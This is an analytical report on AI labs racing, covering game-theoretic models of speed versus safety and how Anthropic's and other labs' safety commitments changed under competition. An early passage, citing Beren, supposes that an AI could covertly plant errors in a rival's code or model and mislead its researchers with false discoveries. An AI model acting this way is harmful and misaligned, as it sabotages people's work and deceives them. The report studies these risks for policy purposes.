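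### From a capability lead to power

How long a leader has to turn its capability into power depends on the kind of power it wants. If rivals become safe once they reach some fixed level, such as the ability to defend their computers against any known attack, a leader with a four-month lead has only those four months. If the outcome depends on relative strength, a leader that is 16 times ahead keeps its opportunity for as long as that ratio lasts. Nuclear deterrence is closer to the first case, because a country with a few secure weapons can deter one with thousands.

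Automated research would probably speed up some routes to power before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slower gains in work that depends on the physical world or on judgement. Hacking is mostly the first kind of work. A leader with a much better model could need only days to attack a rival's computers, but years to build factories, even with excellent designs.

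Beren suggests that an AI could attack a rival subtly by putting small errors into the rival's code or model, so that training went badly for reasons its engineers could not find. The AI could also mislead the rival's researchers with convincing but false discoveries. He thinks cyber defence generally has the advantage, but suspects that a superintelligence would be a very powerful attacker.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI systems cannot become good at most things without practice, and that labs lack the data to practise on. Simulations would not solve this, in part because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. If so, a lab might build an AI that was unmatched at programming but still mediocre at diplomacy, war or running a factory. The lab would have to put its AI to work in the world to teach it these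 skills, and rivals and governments could then see what the lab was doing and respond.

According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed a paper with more than 20 researchers, warning that a company or state with a large lead in AI could gain exceptional economic, military and technological power. The paper does not establish that a lead of a few months would be long enough to gain this power.

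Beren argues that if a singleton would be bad, even a lab that cannot win has a reason to race, because a close rival leaves the leader less time to seize control. Such a lab might instead keep up by copying, which would also limit the leader's time without advancing the frontier.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful test would be to track the pace of progress at two or more leading labs for another year or two, including their unreleased models. If computing grows steadily and progress settles at about twice its old speed, the feedback loop from AI speeding up AI research is strong but limited. If progress reaches three and then five times its old speed, with no matching rise in computing or staff, the case for a runaway lead becomes much stronger. Researchers would also need to compare the labs directly, because they could all speed up without the gap between them growing.

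Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how fast their training methods improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI use, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing would give the best evidence on bottlenecks. An easier substitute would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling researchers alone sped up progress only a little but doubling both sped it up a lot, computing would be the constraint.

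Outsiders can collect a few weaker signs themselves. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise if better methods raise the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can make more. But a surge in ordinary customer demand would raise the price too.

Labs control most of the important data, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It also warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. So a lab could gain a lasting lead before anyone outside it could reliably tell.

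## Does rivalry make developers less careful? What the models show

If automated research can turn a small lead into a lasting one, a lab has a strong reason to automate research first, but careful testing takes time. Since 2013, economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice between speed and care. The models show which features of a race make it advantageous to be less careful, though they can't predict what a real lab will do. Their results differ because they are based on different assumptions.

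### How much a leader can afford to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

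A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s − D*. Winning is then worth just under *s − D* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster, while losing is worth *(1 − e)s*. The follower will undercut the leader if

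*s − D > (1 − e)s*, which means *s > D/e*

The leader can therefore keep its lead with a safety level of *D/e*, and going lower would only add risk. If *D/e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.3 and still be sure of winning, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to the leader's victory. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The follower could still win by choosing just below 0.3, but it gains nothing by doing so, because losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. Halving the enmity therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent, with the lead unchanged.

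This supports one of the main hopes about coexistence, that labs will be more careful if they lose less by coming second. But coexistence may also shrink the lead. If followers catch up cheaply and *D* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 1 to one third to keep the leader's safety at 0.3. When two teams are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero. A crowded field is therefore safer in this model only if enmity falls proportionally more than the lead.

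Developers could try to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. If such a promise reduced enmity from 1 to 0.75, the leader's safety in the example would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. The promise would lower enmity less for a lab that fears what its rival would do with the power, because a share of the profits doesn't remove that fear.

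### More teams and better-informed teams

To compare whole classes of races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race. If it is low, a team can win by skimping on precautions. With *μ* at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
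|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

When everyone's capability is public, having five teams instead of two raises the risk in every case, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *μ* at 6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team will rarely beat four others.

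Throughout the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is. A leader that knows a rival is close would cut its safety drastically, but a team that can't tell whether the race is close has no reason to. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were nearly this ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now compare their AI systems on dozens of public benchmarks, which would make the race more dangerous if Armstrong's model is right about the effect of information.

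### When luck matters and laggards gamble

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability

*e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))*

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98 per cent chance if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger improvement in the odds.

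Luck also changes the effect of information. When capabilities become public, some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, with little room for luck, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. As an example of ignorance driving a race, they cite the atomic bomb, which American scientists built partly because they feared that Germany was close to having one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

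Armstrong and colleagues' model also implies that a race becomes more dangerous as the laggard catches up. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will wait unless it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close may deploy a dangerous version because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

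In their model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a state uses the mild version of a weapon, which carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, because the powerful version carries a 20 per cent risk. If researchers cut the risk of the powerful version to 10 per cent, the state may switch to it, doubling the risk of disaster from 5 to 10 per cent.

### Why firms might race towards a disaster they fear

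A disaster that would hurt every firm may do little to discourage any one of them from racing. Suppose that deploying a new AI system causes disaster with probability *p*, whoever deploys it first, and that each firm loses *K* in a disaster. If a successful system is worth *W* to the firm that deploys first and *L* to the other, going first is worth *(1 − p)W − pK* and coming second is worth *(1 − p)L − pK*. The advantage of going first is *(1 − p)(W − L)*, which does not depend on *K*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that firms in this position will race however large the catastrophe would be. The result depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. A firm that could make its own system much safer than its rival's would still have a reason to take its time.

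In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

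A firm can have reason to join a race to build AGI even if it would not build AGI without rivals. Suppose that AGI would be worth 100 to its builder if it went well and −200 to every firm if it went badly, with a 40 per cent chance of going badly. Its expected value to the builder is 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if three rivals are going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −80. If it joins and has a one in four chance of winning, it can expect 15 − 80 = −65. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of disaster to 45 per cent. Dziuda makes the same point in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, and her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in the race.

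In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to separate the reasons AI labs rush. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to research while AI goes from automating programming to surpassing every human scientist. Delay reduces the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting.

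Three labs bound by one rule to the same pace would accept a month's delay if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it would require a cut of 0.75 points. It would require another 7.5 points because the delay also loses it ground in the contest to be the market leader. Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four or five.

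These figures illustrate the argument but do not measure the danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race that fast. The model therefore can't show that labs are racing, only that if they are, and if delay is as valuable as Gan assumes, impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain the racing without the prize.

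The effect of the number of labs also depends on the assumption that an additional lab adds no danger if all labs keep the same pace. If each lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

Gan finds that if every lab published all its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, so labs would slow to the common pace without any rule. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some results, and publishing everything immediately would also help foreign rivals.

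### When rivals can respond to one another

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be only once, whereas real labs make that choice repeatedly and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

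Suppose that profits grow by 30 per cent a year if both firms go at full speed, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research then reduces annual profit growth by about 15 percentage points. If racing ahead carries an effective disaster risk of more than 15 per cent a year, both firms are better off holding back together, though each may still race to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, and that racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. In between, either outcome can be stable, so two firms will race if they expect each other to race but could hold back if they expect restraint.

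Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that sees its rival show restraint can respond in kind. If new AI models stay hidden inside a company for a while, a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' model instead warns that information can make the race more dangerous. The newer model fits the labs better on this point, since they watch one another and change course every few months. But the labs also keep their best AI models in-house, which is the condition under which Fudenberg and Koh expect restraint to fail.

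Trust matters as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. Speeding up detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out before stopping itself.

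### When regulating a race helps

Even when a race is risky, regulation may not make the racers better off. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, explores this with a model in which developers advance in rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a setback and lose everything.

Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that the prize is so large that other gains and costs can be ignored. Two careless developers would share the prize, as two careful ones would, but they would get it in two-thirds of the time, so they would earn more per month if the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent. Above 33 per cent, both would do better to be careful, but a careless developer can still beat a careful one and take the whole prize. A developer that thinks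 its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless will therefore skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78 per cent.

When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, a rule that made both developers careful would help them. At lower risks the rule would slow down worthwhile work, and at higher risks they would be careful anyway. These limits depend on the assumption that a setback hurts only the careless developer. If it also hurt the public, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

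### How rivalry could make developers more careful

Most of these models assume that safety only slows a developer down. But a business whose AI agent pays its invoices loses money when the agent makes mistakes, so it will pay more for a reliable one. If that revenue buys enough computing power to halve the slowdown from safety, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can maintain a safety level of *2D/e*. With a lead (*D*) of 0.3 and enmity (*e*) of 1, its safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the same increase as halving enmity would give.

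Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. The Civitas Institute, an American think tank that favours a competitive AI market, says competition will produce well-behaved AI only if this condition is met. It thinks buyers are becoming better informed, partly because a California law, SB 53, requires labs to disclose some safety information. But even a well-informed buyer mostly pays to avoid its own losses, so an accounting firm, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a virus.

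Legal liability could make developers pay for harm to strangers. Unlike a shared disaster, a penalty paid only by the developer of the failed system stays in that developer's calculation. If the risk of failure is 10 per cent and going first is worth $100 billion more than coming second, the penalty must exceed $900 billion to deter a developer. Hardly any company could pay that much, and bankruptcy limits what a court can collect. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

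Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that a developer should not always pay for all the harm it causes. If customers gain three times as much from a product as a monopolist earns in profit, a monopolist that paid for all the harm would hold back products worth releasing. It would make the right choice if it paid for a quarter of the harm. With two firms, even well-designed liability may fail, because the advantage of being first can push both to release too early.

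But Choi and colleagues also find that rivalry can make firms too slow. If their systems are similar and laboratory tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from its mistakes. This result assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

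Anthropic has a theory of how competition can improve safety, which it calls a "race to the top". The theory is that when one lab adopts a good practice, customers, employees and regulators ask the others why they haven't, and the others copy it. One example Amodei has given is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic invested in it early and lost an advantage when other labs followed, but on this theory the copying makes the whole industry safer.

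Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers some support, because a firm that credibly commits to more caution leads its rivals to slow down too. Even if a rival takes advantage of a lab's caution, the race may end with a safer winner. For example, if the leader has a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 and commits to safety of 0.8, the follower can win with safety just under 0.5, which is still higher than the 0.3 the leader would otherwise have chosen. Few labs would accept that outcome, since a team with enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

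Gan's model is less encouraging. When one lab slows down, its rivals' chances of winning improve. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, but each extra month of speed may improve their odds by more than before. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow as well only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With five labs, the prize has to be worth more than 15 times what each lab keeps. In either case, if the prize is worth less than that, the other labs speed up.

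A race to the top is therefore most plausible for practices that take little time or that customers value. Interpretability is a good candidate, since understanding a model can help a lab improve it. Rivals are unlikely to copy a lab's long delay before release, because they would give up the advantage they gained from it.

### Experiments and other industries

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

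The two effects the researchers had predicted did not appear. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind.

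The effect of falling behind fits Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's account of laggards, but the evidence for it is weak. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments with contests outside AI, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

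The closest real case may be the race among biologists to be the first to publish a protein's structure, which the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied in *Race to the Bottom*. Researchers expected more competition over the most promising structures, so they finished those faster, and the quality of the work was lower. The pattern was weaker among groups with less interest in publishing first. A poor protein structure does much less harm than an unsafe AI would, but the study measures the trade-off between speed and care assumed in the models.

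Customers sometimes push competing firms to be less careful. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, because drivers wanted a pass and could go elsewhere, while the pollution harmed other people. An AI lab is in a similar position when a customer wants a model that refuses fewer requests.

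Competition between hospitals can make care worse or better. Carol Propper and colleagues found that competition between English hospitals in the 1990s shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, but raised death rates after heart attacks, which nobody published at the time. After a reform in 2006, hospitals competed for patients at prices fixed by the government. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that heart-attack deaths then fell where there was more competition. AI labs could likewise compete to reduce the mistakes that customers see every day. But hospitals treat enough heart attacks for differences in care to show up in death rates, while AI catastrophes are too rare to use for comparing labs.

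## How safety commitments changed under competition

Most of the models predict that labs will be least careful when a rival is close and losing would do them great harm. If the models are right, promises that labs made early in the race should have weakened as their rivals got closer. Labs publish their safety frameworks in dated versions, so anyone can compare them to see whether the promises weakened. A weaker promise doesn't prove that competition was the cause, though. Keeping the promise might have cost the lab revenue even without a close rival, or the lab might have changed its mind about the danger.

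### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eight more versions had followed by July 2026. The first version matched safeguards to capabilities in steps called AI Safety Levels, named after the levels of protection in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous before the next level of safeguards was ready, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

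The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the testing requirements. Staff no longer had to use tests fixed in advance, and they had six months between full assessments instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

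The second version included an exception to the promise to pause, well before Anthropic removed that promise. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But it narrowed one of those safeguards, the security standard for the third safety level. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic didn't have to defend against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee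 from stealing a model.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The timing suggests that the company may have been unable to meet the old wording in time for the launch. Its stated reason for the change was that the third level is mainly meant to keep large numbers of people from getting help with weapons, and it thought they were more likely to get that help by tricking the model than by stealing it. Anthropic did not mention competition, so its role here is at most an inference.

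### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026 removed the general promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

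| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Don't train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Risk to be controlled | That of Anthropic's own models | That of all developers' models together |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required when a model reaches a threshold | A company plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
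| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's plan for itself differs most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to AI that automates research. At that point, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to show that even a well-funded state could not steal its models for a catastrophic attack, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all important development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models for hidden aims. Anthropic could do all of this and still not meet the recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

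The plan does produce some work that outsiders can check. Anthropic aimed to find more ways around its biological weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But the company describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

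The new policy also requires Anthropic to explain its decision when it goes ahead despite a high risk. If it argues mainly that other labs' models pose the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must then both approve the decision, which the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally make on their own.

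### When Anthropic must delay

The only two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
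| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay development and deployment until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

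The first promise applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers anything under two months insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing while it waits, the promise can require a delay of at most two months, even if the safeguards need six. The old promise had no such limit. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can use its lead to work on safety without losing the race, and Anthropic has promised to do roughly that.

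The second promise requires good evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless competitor is enough to prevent it from applying. If Anthropic were 80 per cent confident in each of four competitors, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 41 per cent confident in all four. Labs also keep their best models in-house, which makes the evidence harder to get.

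Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the case in which the models predict the most pressure to be careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. However, its policy does not require such a pause, so the company could continue without breaking it.

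### A threshold that moved as Anthropic approached it

A model can cross the research threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI could double the pace of progress, so that one year brings what used to take two. If computing and better methods normally multiply a model's effective training ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it 81-fold in a year.

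Anthropic revised the second test twice within five months of introducing it. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the test concerned the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. The test compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, the company added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. It also replaced the requirement that continued progress "could" bring more acceleration with a requirement that this "seems likely".

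Suppose models used to improve by 14 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 7 without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace, which satisfies the first comparison in the April version. It doesn't satisfy the July version, because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a steady pace might just continue, and says it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable definition of the danger, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was getting close to it.

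For months, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the older version of this threshold. Two weeks before it dropped the promise to pause, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have triggered new requirements under the old policy. No public evidence shows that this is why Anthropic rewrote the policy when it did.

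In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

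On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably had not crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

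Under the policy, this finding alone does not require a delay. OpenAI is also automating its research, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The finding does, however, require outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits information that matters to the conclusion. Zinner found no version of the policy later than July's, although Anthropic was considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

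### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic gives competition as its reason for dropping the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, told TIME in February 2026 that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This evidence that competition led to the change comes from Anthropic itself, which benefits from the explanation. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

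The argument depends on how the other labs respond. Suppose three labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a combined risk of about 14 per cent. If one pauses and the others change nothing, the risk falls to just under 10 per cent. The pause would leave the world no safer if the risk from each of the other two rose by nearly half, to about 7.4 per cent. That might happen if the lab that paused had supplied most of the safety methods the others used, or if its customers moved to the most careless lab. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either effect.

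The argument is also stronger against a long pause than a short one. A lab that stopped for three years would lose its customers, its best researchers and its access to current models, but a lab that stopped for a month to improve its security could still study and sell its existing models. The old promise covered both kinds of pause. Anthropic could have kept a limited version, such as a promise to wait up to two months for missing safeguards whatever its rivals did.

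Defenders of the rewrite point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. In their view, outsiders were wrong to treat the policy as binding. At least one critic replies that employees had told outsiders the policy was an explicit commitment and invited them to hold the company to it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can reserve the right in writing to change a promise while its staff use that promise to win people's trust.

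Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list, which also mentions the company's computing deals, its spending on faster AI research and a remark that a lab can't do safety from second place. Calvin adds that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to satisfy the law, and that it contains nothing binding on models the company uses only in-house. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the disadvantages were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

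Amodei has since promised more generally that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't. The 2023 policy was meant to solve this problem by linking particular test results to particular safeguards. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Arguments can be adapted to new dangers, but people who want to go ahead may be too easily convinced by their own arguments.

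### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, published ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It has also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

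The last condition still allows safeguards to decline gradually. If a rival's filters stop 50 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The text shows that competition could be a reason to weaken a safeguard, but not that OpenAI has weakened one.

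Google DeepMind took a similar position in its framework of February 2025. It presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if other developers with equally capable models did not adopt them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list steps it would take before relaxing a safeguard. Anthropic later separated its company plan from its industry recommendations for much the same reasons.

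Meta's framework of the same month also made its commitment depend on competitors, though less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list, such as an attack with a biological weapon, if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that could guide someone through making such a weapon, an equally dangerous model from Meta might fall below this limit because it would not be unique. The wording may simply reflect the view that only added danger matters, so it is only an inference that competition motivated it.

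xAI's framework of August 2025 set its limits mainly by test scores. For example, its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about weapons. A fixed score doesn't loosen when a rival behaves badly, but a lab can still choose an easy test.

These clauses could lead labs to relax their safeguards one after another. If one lab releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its own because the added risk is small, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Each lab could find its own step acceptable because it compares itself with a market that is already less safe. Anthropic's clause about matching stronger competitors encourages caution, but it requires a delay only if all of them are careful, while a single careless release can be enough to justify relaxing safeguards.

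### Late reports and shorter tests

Labs have also fallen short of commitments without changing the text. Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, although anyone could use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. It had also promised to finish its safety framework by May, but did so three months late.

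The causes of these delays are mostly guesswork. All three companies were releasing models quickly in a close race, and publishing a report after the launch lets a lab start selling sooner. But a small safety team, poor planning or indifference could also have caused the delays. None of the companies blamed a competitor for its late report.

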